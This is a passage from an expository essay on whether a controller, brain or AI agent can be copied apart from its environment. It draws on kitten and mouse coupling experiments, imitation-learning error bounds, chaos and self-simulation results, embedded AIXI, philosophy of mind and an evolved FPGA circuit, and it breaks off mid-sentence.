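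A recording can also replace the pole. If a copy of the controller receives the recorded tilts 1, 0.5 and 0.25, it outputs −0.7, −0.35 and −0.175, exactly as the original did. The copy isn't controlling anything, though, because its outputs don't affect the next tilt. Recorded inputs are therefore a good way to check that a copy is exact, but a poor way to check that a changed controller works.

Suppose a programmer mistypes the rule as $u = -0.1x$. On a real pole, the tilt would grow by a tenth at each step and reach 2.6 degrees by step ten. On the recording, the faulty controller's push is wrong by 0.6 at first but by only 0.0006 at step ten. The error shrinks with the recorded tilts, which shrink because the original controller was pushing correctly. Tests that replay recorded user conversations to a new chatbot have the same weakness.

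### Animals that see a recording

Biologists have run similar comparisons on living brains, most famously in Richard Held and Alan Hein's *Movement-Produced Stimulation in the Development of Visually Guided Behavior* (1963). Held and Hein reared ten pairs of kittens, most of them in darkness except for three hours a day in a lit drum. One kitten of each pair walked around the drum while the other rode in a basket mechanically linked to the first, so that both moved the same way and saw nearly the same things. The passenger was in an open loop because its own movements did not change where it went, although nothing was recorded and played back.

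Held and Hein then put each kitten on a bridge across a sheet of glass, with a surface just below the glass on one side and a deep drop on the other. The kittens that had walked stepped down on the shallow side in all twelve of their trials. The passengers showed no sign of telling the sides apart. In 1970 Hein and colleagues repeated the comparison within individual kittens, each of which saw with one eye while walking and with the other while riding as a passenger. Each kitten later passed the test with the eye it had used while walking and failed with the other, so a general reluctance to move did not explain the passengers' failure.

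Other researchers had trouble reproducing these results. In 1988 Walk and colleagues suggested that the passive kittens had simply paid less attention. Passive kittens that watched toy cars race round a track learned to avoid the deep side without having walked. Kittens that had as much light but nothing interesting to watch did not learn. Experiments on people wearing prisms that shift the visual scene have also produced conflicting results. Held's group found that people adapted when they moved themselves and hardly at all when somebody moved them, while others found adaptation with no movement.

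Even if Held and Hein were right, their kittens would not contradict the keystroke tape, because the two kittens in a pair did not receive the same input. The mechanism relayed only the visual part of the walking kitten's experience to the passenger. The walker also had signals from its muscles and a record, somewhere in its brain, of the commands it had sent to its legs. The passenger had different signals from its own body, which did not match what it saw.

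*Sensorimotor Mismatch Signals in Primary Visual Cortex of the Behaving Mouse* (2012), by Keller, Bonhoeffer and Hübener, describes brain cells that respond differently to a live scene and a recording of it. The researchers held a mouse's head still while it ran on a ball, and a virtual scene moved past at the speed of its running. At random moments they froze the scene for a second. In other sessions they played back the same moving scene, freezes included, regardless of how the mouse ran. Some cells in the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, responded strongly when the scene froze during live running and less to the same freeze in playback. The pictures were the same in both conditions, but the cells also received signals related to the mouse's movement, and running drove many of them directly. Keller and colleagues suggested that the cortex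 compares signals from the eyes with what the movement should have produced.

A later mouse experiment from Keller's group was closer to the kitten experiment. In *Visuomotor Coupling Shapes the Functional Development of Mouse Visual Cortex* (2017), Attinger, Wang and Keller reared some mice with a virtual scene that followed their running and others with a scene that did not. Their cells' responses to a mismatch between running and vision depended strongly on which scene the mice had grown up with. This supports Held's view that coupling affects development, though the experiment measured cell activity and did not test whether the mice would step over a visual cliff.

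### A partner who doesn't answer

When the environment is another person, a recording cannot respond as that person would. In 1985 Lynne Murray and Colwyn Trevarthen let infants of six to twelve weeks and their mothers see and hear each other over a video link. They then showed each infant a recording of its mother from part of a happy exchange. Her smiles and words were the same as before, but they were no longer responses to what the infant was doing. The infants looked away more and seemed puzzled or distressed.

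Murray and Trevarthen tested very few infants, and a baby who sees the replay second may respond differently because of tiredness. Rochat, Neisser and Marian (1998), in *Are Young Infants Sensitive to Interpersonal Contingency?*, found no reliable difference between infants' responses to live and replayed mothers at two to three months. Nadel and colleagues (1999), in *Expectancies for Social Contingency in 2-Month-Olds*, found a difference. They switched from live to replay and back to live without a break, which makes tiredness a less likely explanation. Stormark and Braarud (2004) reported that infants of two to four months looked at their mothers less during the replay. The effect seems to appear on some measures but not all, and it remains uncertain how reliably infants show it at two months.

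In *Stability of Coordination Requires Mutuality of Interaction in a Model of Embodied Agents*, Froese and Di Paolo (2008) evolved pairs of simulated agents that could find each other and keep up a pattern of joint movement despite random noise. They did not select the agents for telling a live partner from a recorded one. Yet when they replaced one partner with a recording of its movements from a successful run, the other could not establish the pattern. Tiredness or mood can't explain this failure, because the agents were simulated. The pattern was stable only while both agents kept adjusting to each other.

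The recorded partner has the same defect as the recorded pushes. Noise makes the second run differ slightly from the first, and a live partner would correct the difference, but a recorded one continues unchanged. Without the noise, an agent restarted from its earlier state would repeat its movements, as the second computer did with the keystroke tape.

Froese, Gershenson and Rosenblueth (2013), in *The Dynamically Extended Mind*, make a stronger claim for coupling. They answer critics who say that interacting with a mind does not make something part of it. Their argument uses chaos, a kind of irregular motion in which tiny differences grow quickly. By the Poincaré-Bendixson theorem, a smooth system with only two changing quantities and no outside input cannot be chaotic. They therefore looked for a simulated agent with at most two neurons whose activity becomes chaotic when it interacts with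 another agent through sound. They report that the coupled networks have properties that the same networks cannot have in isolation, and conclude that the interaction is part of the system.

An earlier result of Beer's, which Froese and colleagues discuss, limits what this shows about recordings. Beer had made a two-neuron network chaotic by feeding it a sine wave. So the network needs an outside signal to become chaotic, but the signal needn't respond to the network. Froese and colleagues accept this, and say that the sine wave is not part of the system because it doesn't depend on the network. That is a reasonable way to decide what belongs to a system, but a recording of the partner's sound could still drive the same network through the same chaotic activity, provided that the network starts in the same state and the computer does the same arithmetic. Because the activity is chaotic, even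 a small mismatch in the starting state would soon make the replay diverge from the original.

### Building a controller from recordings

An engineer can also use a recording to build a new controller instead of playing it back. In imitation learning, a program learns from recordings of an expert which action goes with which situation. In the simplest form, behaviour cloning, the program trains only on the recordings, without trying out its own actions. The resulting controller resembles the expert but is not an exact copy, and its mistakes can lead it into situations that no recording contains.

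Ross and Bagnell, in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), calculated how much this can worsen performance. Suppose a task lasts $T$ steps and each step is scored from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst possible). Suppose also that, in situations the expert encounters, the imitator picks a different action from the expert with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step.

Until its first mistake, the imitator is in a situation that the expert would also have reached, so the chance that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon$. After that, it may be somewhere the expert never went, where the recordings guarantee nothing. The worst case is a cost of 1 at step $t$ and at every later step, which makes $T - t + 1$ steps. Adding up over all the steps at which the first mistake could come gives

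$$\text{extra cost} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T-t+1) \;=\; \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2} \;\le\; \varepsilon T^2.$$

Suppose an imitation driver makes a mistake once in 1,000 steps, leaves the road when it does, and stays off because it has never seen how to get back. It spends an average of 4.9 steps off the road on a drive of 100 steps, and 18.8 on a drive of 200, nearly four times as many. If it could return to the road at the next step, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2. The time off the road grows roughly with the square of the drive's length because the driver cannot undo its mistakes.

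One remedy is to train the learner on the situations its own actions lead to. In DAgger, a method Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, the learner acts, an expert gives the right action for each situation the learner reached, and the learner trains on those answers. The learner's extra errors then grow only in proportion to $T$, provided that the expert could recover from a single mistake with few further errors. This method needs an expert who can judge new situations, so a recording isn't enough.

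Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that an imitator trained only on recordings often does better than the older bound suggests. Their reasoning is simplest when the expert always acts the same way in the same situation. Let $p$ be the probability that the imitator departs from the expert anywhere in a run, and let $R$ be the largest possible difference in total cost between two runs. A run without a departure has no extra cost, so the average extra cost is at most $pR$.

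The learner chooses among a finite set $\Pi$ of candidate rules, one of which is the expert's, and training penalises a rule for each recorded action to which it gave a low probability. After $n$ recorded runs, $p$ is at most roughly $\log|\Pi|/n$, regardless of the run's length. If each step can cost up to 1, then $R = T$ and the bound on the extra cost grows in proportion to $T$. If the whole run either passes or fails, then $R = 1$ and the bound doesn't grow with length.

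This doesn't contradict Ross and Bagnell, who took $\varepsilon$ as given. When one rule applies at every step, a longer recording contains more examples of it, so $\varepsilon$ shrinks as $T$ grows. Foster and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the candidate rules, questioning a live expert cannot improve on this result in general. Their experiments included text generation, where a language model learns from recorded text and then continues from its own words. But learning this well from recordings depends on the expert's rule being among the candidates and on having enough recorded runs.

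The bound also helps little when actions vary continuously, as a push does. A learned push will almost never equal the expert's exactly, so $p$ is close to 1 however good the imitation is. Measuring the size of the difference instead can also mislead. Suppose a controller has kept a pole within 0.001 degrees of upright throughout a recording. The rule "never push" differs from the recorded pushes by at most 0.0007, which looks like an excellent match. But on a live pole that starts at 0.001 degrees, the rule lets the tilt grow to about 1.5 degrees in 40 steps.

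That example relies on a pole that falls unless something holds it up. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning When Actions Are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that the same thing can happen in systems where disturbances die out quickly. For some tasks, even when the expert's rule is smooth and deterministic, any smooth, deterministic imitator has an error in live use that is exponentially larger, in the number of steps, than its error on the recordings. This happens because the same recordings can fit two different systems, and a correction that steadies one may make the other unstable. The expert never strayed far enough from its path to show which correction is right, so more ingenious training on the same data doesn't help.

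Simchowitz and colleagues also found ways to avoid this problem. The recordings can cover a wide enough range of situations, or the imitator can be more complicated, for instance by remembering earlier situations or making random choices in a way that depends on its current situation. Their experiments support a robotics technique called action chunking, in which a robot commits to several moves at a time. This is a very short open loop, which a system that settles by itself, like the hanging pole in oil, can tolerate.

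These bounds don't apply to someone who can copy the expert's program, because the program also covers situations that no recording contains. The results therefore count against replaying a controller's recorded pushes where small differences grow, and against imitating it from recordings that don't show how to recover. If coupling matters to development as Held believed, they also count against expecting a second system to learn the same skills from what the first one saw. They don't count against connecting a copy of the controller's program and state to a live pole, the only stand-in here that closed the gap in the table.

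## Can the environment be simulated along with the system?

A copied controller still needs a pole to balance, so the obvious reply to the coupling argument is to simulate the pole too. Even Wegner granted that the combined system would then be algorithmic. A few lines of code can simulate one pole on one cart, but a busy street is much harder to simulate because small errors grow, the simulator may be too small or too slow, and some of the inputs are unknown.

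### Errors that double

Consider an environment whose state is a single number $x$ between 0 and 1, with one rule for every step:

$$x \;\to\; 4x(1-x).$$

Starting from 0.3, it goes to 0.84 and then 0.5376. Starting from 0.3001, it goes to 0.8402 and then 0.5372, so the two runs look alike at first. After thirteen steps, one is at 0.988 and the other at 0.500.

Writing $x$ as $\sin^2(\pi\theta)$ shows why. The rule then gives $4\sin^2(\pi\theta)\cos^2(\pi\theta) = \sin^2(2\pi\theta)$, so each step doubles $\theta$ and any error in it. An error of $10^{-16}$ reaches order one when $2^n = 10^{16}$, after about $n = 53$ steps. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about sixteen significant digits, so after some fifty steps the simulated $x$ bears no relation to the true one.

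Each extra decimal digit of precision keeps the simulation accurate for only about 3.3 more steps, so a run of 1,000 steps needs about 300 digits. A programmer can supply that many, but nobody can measure a real room that precisely. Chaos therefore prevents a simulation from matching one particular history of a physical environment for long. A digital environment avoids this problem, because a second computer that starts from the same bits and does the same arithmetic will repeat even a chaotic run exactly.

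Matching the statistics of many histories is much easier. For almost every starting value, $x$ is below 0.1 about 20% of the time in the long run. A simulation can get this figure right while getting every individual value wrong after step 53. Climate models rely on the same difference to estimate how often a region will have a dry summer without forecasting the weather on a given day decades ahead.

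The accuracy of a simulation also depends on how errors grow in the joint system, and a chaotic or unstable environment may become steady once something controls it. For example, errors in the simulated pole's tilt grow when the program leaves out the controller and shrink when it includes it, so simulating both together is more accurate than simulating the pole alone.

### A simulator inside the world it simulates

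Suppose a world consists of 100 switches, and 40 of them make up a computer. The world has $2^{100}$ possible states and the computer only $2^{40}$, so the computer can't store an arbitrary state of its world under any encoding.

A computer that simulates its whole world also seems to face an infinite regress, because it has to simulate itself simulating the world, and so on. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) concludes from an argument of this kind that nobody can simulate a universe from within, however powerful computers become.

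*What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* (Wolpert, 2024) proves that the regress does not make the simulation impossible, using a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene that lets a program work with its own complete text. Let $q$ be a program that takes the text of any program $p$, writes down the text of "run $p$ with its own text as input", and then does some chosen job on what it has written. When $q$ runs with its own text as input, it writes down the text of "run $q$ with its own text as input", which is the program that is running. The text stays finite because $q$ appears in it only twice, once as instructions and once as data. *The expressiveness of quasiperiodic and minimal shifts of finite type* (2018) uses the same technique to construct a set of tiles that simulates itself.

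In Wolpert's version, the chosen job is to calculate the future of the world. Let $w_0$ be the starting state of everything outside the computer, $n$ the program in the computer, and $g(\Delta t, w_0, n)$ the state of the whole world, computer included, after a time $\Delta t$. If a program can calculate $g$, Kleene's theorem provides a program $n^*$ with

$$T_{n^*}(w_0) = g(\Delta t,\, w_0,\, n^*),$$

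where $T_{n^*}(w_0)$ is the output of $n^*$ on input $w_0$. The same $n^*$ works for every $w_0$, though a different $\Delta t$ generally needs a different program.

The regress stops because the simulation lags behind the world. If simulating one step of the world takes ten steps, the state at step 1,000 is ready at step 10,000. During those 1,000 simulated steps, the simulated computer completes only 100 steps of its own simulation, the computer inside that one completes 10, and the next completes 1. The delay is unavoidable if the output is a plain listing of the world's state, because a listing already in memory at the moment it describes would have to contain itself as well as everything else.

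Wolpert assumes a deterministic world whose future a program can calculate. The part of this world outside the computer has finitely many states, while the computer's memory can grow without limit, so the argument about switches does not apply to the lemma. The computer must also receive $w_0$ in full. Wolpert does not claim that our universe meets these conditions, so the lemma shows only that self-simulation is not logically contradictory.

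An earlier paper, *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007), shows that there are limits to what any device can predict about the world it belongs to. The paper describes observation, memory and prediction with one mathematical scheme, in which someone sets up a device and reads its output as the answer to a yes-or-no question. The device cannot answer some questions correctly, whatever the laws of physics are. For example, if it is asked whether its next answer will be "no", both "yes" and "no" are wrong. The limit holds even without chaos or quantum randomness, because the device is part of what the question is about. The self-simulating program avoids this limit because it describes a moment before its own output appears.

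The 2007 paper also defines "strong" inference devices, the counterpart of universal Turing machines. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) states that no two devices can strongly infer each other. A simple game shows the problem with mutual prediction. Two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match, the other if they differ. If each could predict the other perfectly and act on the prediction, both would win, which is impossible. Someone outside the game who has both players' programs and states can still simulate it.

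### Is there a quicker way than running it?

Even a simulator with enough memory may be too slow. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Stephen Wolfram argued that many systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can work out what they will do much faster than by going through each step. His best-known example, rule 30, updates a row of black and white cells. Each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours, and a single black cell grows into a pattern whose middle column looks random.

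A process can look complicated and still be reducible. The map $x \to 4x(1-x)$ is chaotic, but if it starts at $\sin^2(\pi\theta)$, its state after $n$ steps is $\sin^2(2^n\pi\theta)$. A program with enough digits of $\theta$ can calculate this without going through the states in between. Rule 90, which resembles rule 30 but makes a cell black when exactly one of its neighbours is black, also has a shortcut. Starting from one black cell, the black cells in row $n$ match the odd numbers in row $n$ of Pascal's triangle, and a simple test on binary digits gives the colour of any cell.

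Mathematicians have proved that some computations have no large shortcut. In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns showed that giving a machine more time enlarges the set of problems it can solve. For instance, a Turing machine can solve some problems in about $n^3$ steps on inputs of length $n$, but no program can solve them in $n^2$ steps on every input. But theorems of this kind apply only to problems constructed for the purpose, and only to the hardest inputs. In 2019 Wolfram offered a prize for settling whether calculating the $n$th cell of rule 30's middle column always takes at least about $n$ steps. At the time, nobody had proved that even this simple rule has no large shortcut, let alone the weather or a brain.

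A system can also be universal, able to run any program, and still have shortcuts from many starting states. Conway's Game of Life is universal, but an algorithm that Bill Gosper published in 1984 stores the results for blocks of cells it has already processed and can jump billions of steps ahead on regular patterns. Physicists know of no fast general method for simulating quantum systems on ordinary computers, but nobody has proved that none exists. The direct method stores $2^{50}$ numbers, about a million billion, for only 50 interacting two-state particles.

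Where a process is irreducible, we should not expect to forecast its outcome well before it happens. We can still simulate it, because a simulator runs the steps. A joint simulation of the system and its environment that takes a week to reproduce an hour can still be exact, though it is useless if the real system needs an answer within the hour.

### Inputs that no model contains

Cockshott and Michaelson's blank computer could not produce more information than it started with, and the same limit applies to a simulated world. If the real environment receives unpredictable input, the simulation needs a substitute for that input.

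If the probabilities of the environment's effects are known, a random source can replace the environment in the simulation. Wolpert extends his deterministic results to random worlds by giving the machine an extra tape of random bits. Suppose independent draughts tip the controlled pole by random amounts with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. If the controller halves the tilt at each step, the variance $v$ of the tilt settles where $v = 0.25v + \sigma^2$, which gives a standard deviation of about $1.15\sigma$. Simulated draughts with the same $\sigma$ produce the same figure, although no simulated run will match the exact sequence of tilts in a real one.

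If somebody opens a window and the draughts become twice as strong, the simulation's figure will be half the true one. The program cannot correct this without information from the room. Sometimes an engineer doesn't need to know the probability of each pattern of draughts, because the controller limits the combined effect of small draughts whatever their pattern. But this still assumes a limit on how strong a draught can be. Any joint simulation must assume something about what the environment will send, as the simulated users and websites in tests of AI agents do. A copy of the controller alone needs no such assumption.

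### Only what reaches the agent

A simulated environment needs much less detail if it only has to match what one agent can observe. In *AI in a vat* (2025), Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri ask how simple a simulated world can be before the AI system being tested could notice the difference. The title refers to the brain-in-a-vat thought experiment, in which a computer feeds a brain the signals its senses would normally provide.

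They define an agent's interface as the probabilities $p(y_0,\dots,y_t \mid a_0,\dots,a_t)$ of every sequence of outcomes $y$, given every sequence of actions $a$. A world model is any hidden mechanism that produces these probabilities. If two world models have the same interface, no agent limited to those actions and outcomes can tell them apart, however intelligent it is.

To shrink a world model, one merges equivalent states. Let $\kappa(y, s'' \mid a, s)$ be the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ produces outcome $y$ and leads to state $s''$. States $s$ and $s'$ can merge if, for every action $a$, outcome $y$ and group of merged states $C$,

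$$\sum_{s''\in C}\kappa(y,s''\mid a,s) \;=\; \sum_{s''\in C}\kappa(y,s''\mid a,s').$$

This is a probabilistic version of the bisimulation used to distinguish the two vending machines. Rosas and colleagues prove that merging states this way leaves the interface unchanged.

Suppose a wheel has twelve positions, numbered 0 to 11. An agent can press a button that moves the wheel forward one position and can see a lamp that is lit when the position is a multiple of three.

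| Positions that merge | Lamp now | After one press | After two presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 3, 6, 9 | Lit | Dark | Dark |
| 1, 4, 7, 10 | Dark | Dark | Lit |
| 2, 5, 8, 11 | Dark | Lit | Dark |

Three states can replace the twelve. Positions 1 and 2 need separate states even though the lamp is dark at both, because one press reveals the difference. The agent can't tell whether the real wheel has three positions, twelve or three million. But if somebody adds a bell that rings at position 0, all twelve positions become distinguishable, and the three-state model fails.

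Rosas and colleagues use the example of a robot that sees only the colour of the top card of a pack, and can either move that card to the bottom or shuffle the pack. An ordinary pack has about $8\times10^{67}$ orders but only about $5\times10^{14}$ patterns of red and black, so merging orders with the same pattern leaves far fewer states to simulate. They also claim that the robot need only keep count of the red and black cards since the last shuffle. This is true for the first pass through the pack, but after that the cards repeat in the same order, so the model has to store the sequence of colours.

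Suppose an agent can't influence the chaotic map's $x$ and sees only whether it is above one half. Any two starting values eventually give different readings, so no two states can be merged. But the reading is "above" exactly when the next two binary digits of $\theta$ differ. If $\theta$ starts at random, its digits behave like tosses of a fair coin, and so do the readings. A memoryless coin therefore gives the agent the same interface as the map, even though an ordinary computer loses the map's exact history after about fifty steps.

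One finds the coin by merging histories instead of states. Two histories of actions and outcomes belong together if they give the same probabilities for all future outcomes under any future actions. Rosas and colleagues prove that the resulting model is the smallest predictive model, where "predictive" means that the model's state contains no more information about the future than past actions and outcomes do. Other models can be smaller, and some of the smallest use negative "probabilities". These models give the right answers for the interface, but they can't be run forward as a simulated world because a next state can't be drawn with a negative probability.

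This solves much of the problem of size, and sometimes that of chaos too. It doesn't supply missing inputs, because the designer must already have the correct interface or a larger model that generates it. The proofs also require an exact match, and Rosas and colleagues leave approximate models to later work. Finally, the proofs assume a fixed list of actions and outcomes. Such a list could easily miss the input that the pole controller's chip receives through the battery it shares with the motor.

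### Agents that their environment computes

Lewandowski and colleagues start with a grid-world environment and identify an agent within it. The agent is a machine made of input cells, output cells and internal cells. One function turns the input and internal state into an output, and another updates the internal state. The world's ordinary rule for changing cells carries out both functions without a separate processor, and in this sense the environment simulates the agent.

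Moving such an agent to another computer requires its internal cells and a supply of values for the ring of cells around them. The simulator can't calculate those values from the agent and the ring alone, because the ring's next state also depends on cells further out. In the Game of Life, predicting one cell's state one step ahead requires a block of 9 cells, two steps ahead requires 25, and a hundred steps ahead requires 40,401. So the simulator must either start with a much larger region than the agent or receive fresh values for the ring during the run. A designer can use Lewandowski and colleagues' condition for clean input and output channels to check whether an interface of the kind Rosas and colleagues assume exists.

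They also prove that an agent can't realize some sequences of inputs and outputs because it has a finite number of internal cells. Unlimited computing power doesn't necessarily remove the difficulty of modelling a world that contains the modeller. The standard example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical ideal agent, which weighs every environment that a computation can approximate, favours the simpler ones and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it exactly. Like Alexei, the video-game player in Demski and Garrabrant's example, AIXI is outside its environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that AIXI is more powerful than any environment it considers, so its hypotheses don't include a world that contains a second AIXI.

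Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study the most direct repair. Their "joint AIXI" treats its own actions as part of the record it is trying to predict, as though one process produced both the actions and the rest of the record. They test it in a very simple environment, where each action is a 0 or a 1 and the reward equals the action. For some sequences of actions, the predictor never becomes reliably confident that the reward will match the action, and the probability it gives to the whole sequence of correct rewards falls to zero.

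The failure depends on the predictor reserving some probability for the record stopping, which makes its probabilities for the next symbol add up to less than one. If they are rescaled to add up to one, the predictor learns every deterministic environment that keeps responding, whatever the actions. Whether anything similar holds for environments that involve chance is an open problem. Wyeth and Hutter also point out that an adversary chooses the actions that cause the failure, and that joint AIXI might never choose them itself.

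They prefer a different fix, reflective AIXI, in which the agent and the environments it considers can consult the same special source of answers about one another. The agent can then consider worlds that contain agents like itself, but reflective AIXI still assumes unlimited computing power. These difficulties arise when an agent models its own world from inside. A developer who runs a digital agent in a digital test world has the full program and state of both, and can simulate the pair without solving them.

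### Is a joint simulation a copy?

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle argued that even a joint simulation that gets everything right would be only a simulation. Nobody expects a computer model of a rainstorm to leave people drenched, he wrote, so nobody should expect a computer model of understanding to understand anything.

Daniel Dennett and others replied that this depends on what the program simulates. A simulated storm isn't wet, but a simulated adding machine really does add, because it gets 4 from 2 and 2 and anyone can use the answer. Searle later objected that even a real adding machine adds only because people interpret its states as numbers. If so, the same is true of the simulated machine, and the objection gives no reason to say that only one of them calculates.

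David Chalmers gave a general rule for such cases in *The Conscious Mind* (1996). Some properties depend only on a system's causal organisation, the pattern in which its parts affect one another. A system keeps these properties if its parts are replaced by others with the same pattern, and a simulation that reproduces the pattern has them too. Being a calculator is such a property, but being wet isn't, because wetness requires water. Chalmers argued that consciousness also depends only on organisation. He imagined replacing a brain's neurons with chips one at a time and found it implausible that experience would fade while the person noticed nothing. Searle held that minds depend on specific causal powers of brains, which a program doesn't reproduce. Both agree that a simulated storm isn't a real storm, but they disagree about whether simulating a brain would produce a mind.

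Wolpert writes that if a person's universe simulated itself, every instance of the person in it would be that person, and that it would be meaningless to ask which was real. The self-simulation lemma shows only that two sequences of states match, so someone who sides with Searle can accept the proof and still deny that the simulated person is a person.

By Chalmers's rule, a program that carries out the controller's rule step by step contains a working controller, because turning readings into pushes depends only on organisation. A technician could take the controller's program and state out of the simulation, connect them to a real sensor and motor, and balance a real pole, but couldn't take out the simulated pole in the same way.

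This works only if the program represents the agent and its environment separately. In the earlier example, the pole's tilt grew to 1.2 times its size at each step, and the controller subtracted 0.7 times the original tilt. The single rule $x(t+1) = 0.5\,x(t)$ perfectly simulates the pair in still air, giving exactly the same tilts. But it contains neither 1.2 nor 0.7, and it would equally fit a pole whose tilt grows to 1.5 times its size with a controller that subtracts all of the original tilt, so nobody could recover the controller from the rule. A designer can merge environmental states that the agent can't tell apart, but a program that merges the agent with its environment contains no separate agent to copy.

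## Can a computation be separated from its body and hardware?

A technician can take the pole controller out of a simulation because its designer wrote it as a separate program with one input and one output. No one designed the brain to be separable from the body. The two share blood and hormones, and brain cells depend on chemistry that can't be read from their electrical signals. Anyone who wants to copy a brain has to decide how much of the body to include and how much detail to record. Some electronic circuits present the same difficulty.

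### A vat that turns into a body

Philosophers mostly use the brain in a vat, a brain whose sensory input comes from a computer, to ask how we know that the outside world is real. In *Embodiment or Envatment?* (2010), the neuroscientist Diego Cosmelli and the philosopher Evan Thompson asked instead what the vat would have to do. They developed their answer further in *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?* (2011).

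The argument begins with what a vat would need to keep a brain alive. The brain needs a protective fluid, a supply of oxygen and glucose, a pump and a way to remove waste. Busy neurons need more blood than quiet ones, so the supply has to rise and fall region by region. Because the brain also generates much of its own activity, nobody can schedule the supply in advance, and the vat has to respond to the brain from moment to moment.

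The brain in turn regulates its own supplies. When it needs more glucose, it triggers the release of cortisol and adrenaline and holds back insulin, which raises blood glucose. The cortisol then acts on receptors in the brain and adjusts the system that released it. A working vat would need substitutes for the glands involved, controlled by the brain.

To replace the senses, the equipment must also stimulate every fibre of the optic nerve and change the pattern whenever the brain moves its eyes, or would have moved them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had argued that no computer could calculate all this fast enough, and that there are too many possible responses to store. Thompson and Cosmelli conclude that the best and probably only solution is to give the brain real sense organs and limbs, which may be synthetic but not virtual.

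By this point the vat sustains itself, and the brain uses it to act on the outside world and sense the results. Thompson and Cosmelli call any such system a body. Their "null hypothesis", which they would keep until somebody refutes it, is that every adequate vat would be a substitute body.

The argument about the senses is the weakest part, because a simulator needs to calculate only the response to what the brain actually does. It doesn't need to store a response to everything the brain might do, which would require a table of histories like the one that grew too large for the pole controller. Whether it could calculate responses fast enough for a human eye depends on the computer and on how much detail the brain can detect. The argument about blood and hormones doesn't depend on this.

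Thompson and Cosmelli also allow the substitute body to be made of different materials, provided that its functional organisation is similar enough. So even if they are right, a copied brain would need a body, but not the original one. They add that identical inputs would not keep two brains in identical states, because brains are noisy and amplify small differences. So the copy couldn't repeat the original's exact history, just as the simulated weather couldn't, but the probabilities of its possible histories could still match the original's.

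### Driving a process or being part of it

Thompson and Cosmelli argue that a brain needs support and, more strongly, that the smallest system capable of consciousness is a whole organism. They write that a stomach outside the body isn't digesting, even if it goes through the same internal states as a stomach inside one, and that an isolated brain likewise isn't experiencing anything. On the more common view, which they take from the philosopher Ned Block, the body affects experience only by affecting the brain.

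In *Spreading the Joy?* (2009), the philosopher Andy Clark responds to an early version of their argument. He and Chalmers had argued in 1998 that a mind can extend beyond the head, so that a notebook can hold some of a person's beliefs. But Clark thinks the machinery of consciousness is probably inside the head.

Clark rejects the quickest objection to Thompson and Cosmelli, that the body is unnecessary because a brain in a vat would obviously have experiences. Such a vat would have to do all the body's work, so it can't show that the work is unnecessary. If damage destroyed the brain area with which a person sees motion, and a vat supplied the missing signals, the patient would see motion again, but nobody would conclude that this area plays no part in normal sight. Taken to its limit, the objection would also make a single neuron in a sufficiently elaborate vat enough for a mind.

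He relies instead on the difference between driving a process and being part of it. A television transmitter controls the picture on a screen from moment to moment, but it isn't part of the set that produces the picture. The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa accuse defenders of extended minds, including Clark and Chalmers, of ignoring this difference. They hold that one can't infer that a thing is part of a process from the fact that it is coupled to it. Clark agrees, but denies that he and Chalmers made that inference. Their case for the notebook was that its contents guide behaviour much as ordinary beliefs do.

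Adams and Aizawa argue that coupling isn't enough to make something a constituent, but their principle doesn't specify what would be enough. Cosmelli and Thompson argue that nobody has a clear way to separate causes from constituents in the biology of consciousness. They write that where every variable affects every other, arguably nothing smaller than the whole system realises a given property.

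Clark thinks timing might settle the matter. Some theories hold that conscious experience requires groups of neurons to synchronise within milliseconds. Muscles and limbs have mass, so they respond slowly and smooth out rapid changes. If these theories are right, signals from the body can influence this synchronisation but can't take part in it. Clark presents this as a conjecture about present-day humans and says a fast enough link between brain and machine might change the answer.

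Thompson and Cosmelli reply that light crosses the eye in a fraction of the time the brain needs to build up coordinated activity, so the body isn't a slow filter. This is true of incoming light, but a loop that goes out through the eye muscles and back takes much longer, since even a quick eye movement lasts tens of milliseconds. Their stronger reply is that Clark's timing argument concerns the changing contents of experience, such as a glimpse of red, and doesn't explain why a creature is conscious at all. They connect this background consciousness with brain areas that help regulate the body.

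Much of the dispute makes no difference to someone who only wants a copy that behaves like the original. If a hormone affects what the brain does next, a copy with the wrong level of it may behave differently, whether the hormone is part of thinking or only influences it. Whoever makes the copy must record the level or supply it from outside. The dispute does matter to whether a brain that gets these signals from a machine has experiences.

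Clark also discusses a case in which coupling matters for learning but perhaps not afterwards. In experiments on sensory substitution, a camera sends patterns of touch to a blind person's back or tongue. After practice, some users report that the patterns stop feeling like touch and begin to seem like sight, and they duck when a ball comes towards them. This happens only if they learn how moving the camera changes what they feel. The philosopher Alva Noë takes this to show that experience depends on the whole loop of movement and sensation. Clark answers that the loop may matter only because it trains the neurons. If so, a copy that included the trained connections could skip the practice, just as a copy of the keystroke-trained computer's memory could skip the lessons.

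### A circuit that used the rest of its chip

An engineer normally knows which parts of a chip a program depends on. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996), Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used artificial evolution to design a circuit without specifying which properties of the chip it could use.

Thompson used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose cells can perform different logical operations depending on a file of bits. The circuit was a square of 100 cells, with 1,800 bits specifying what the cells did and how they connected. It had to distinguish a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone by giving a steady high voltage for one and a steady low voltage for the other. A human designer would normally use a clock to time the incoming waves. Thompson provided no clock, even though a signal crosses a cell in a few billionths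 of a second and one wave of even the faster tone lasts a ten-thousandth of a second.

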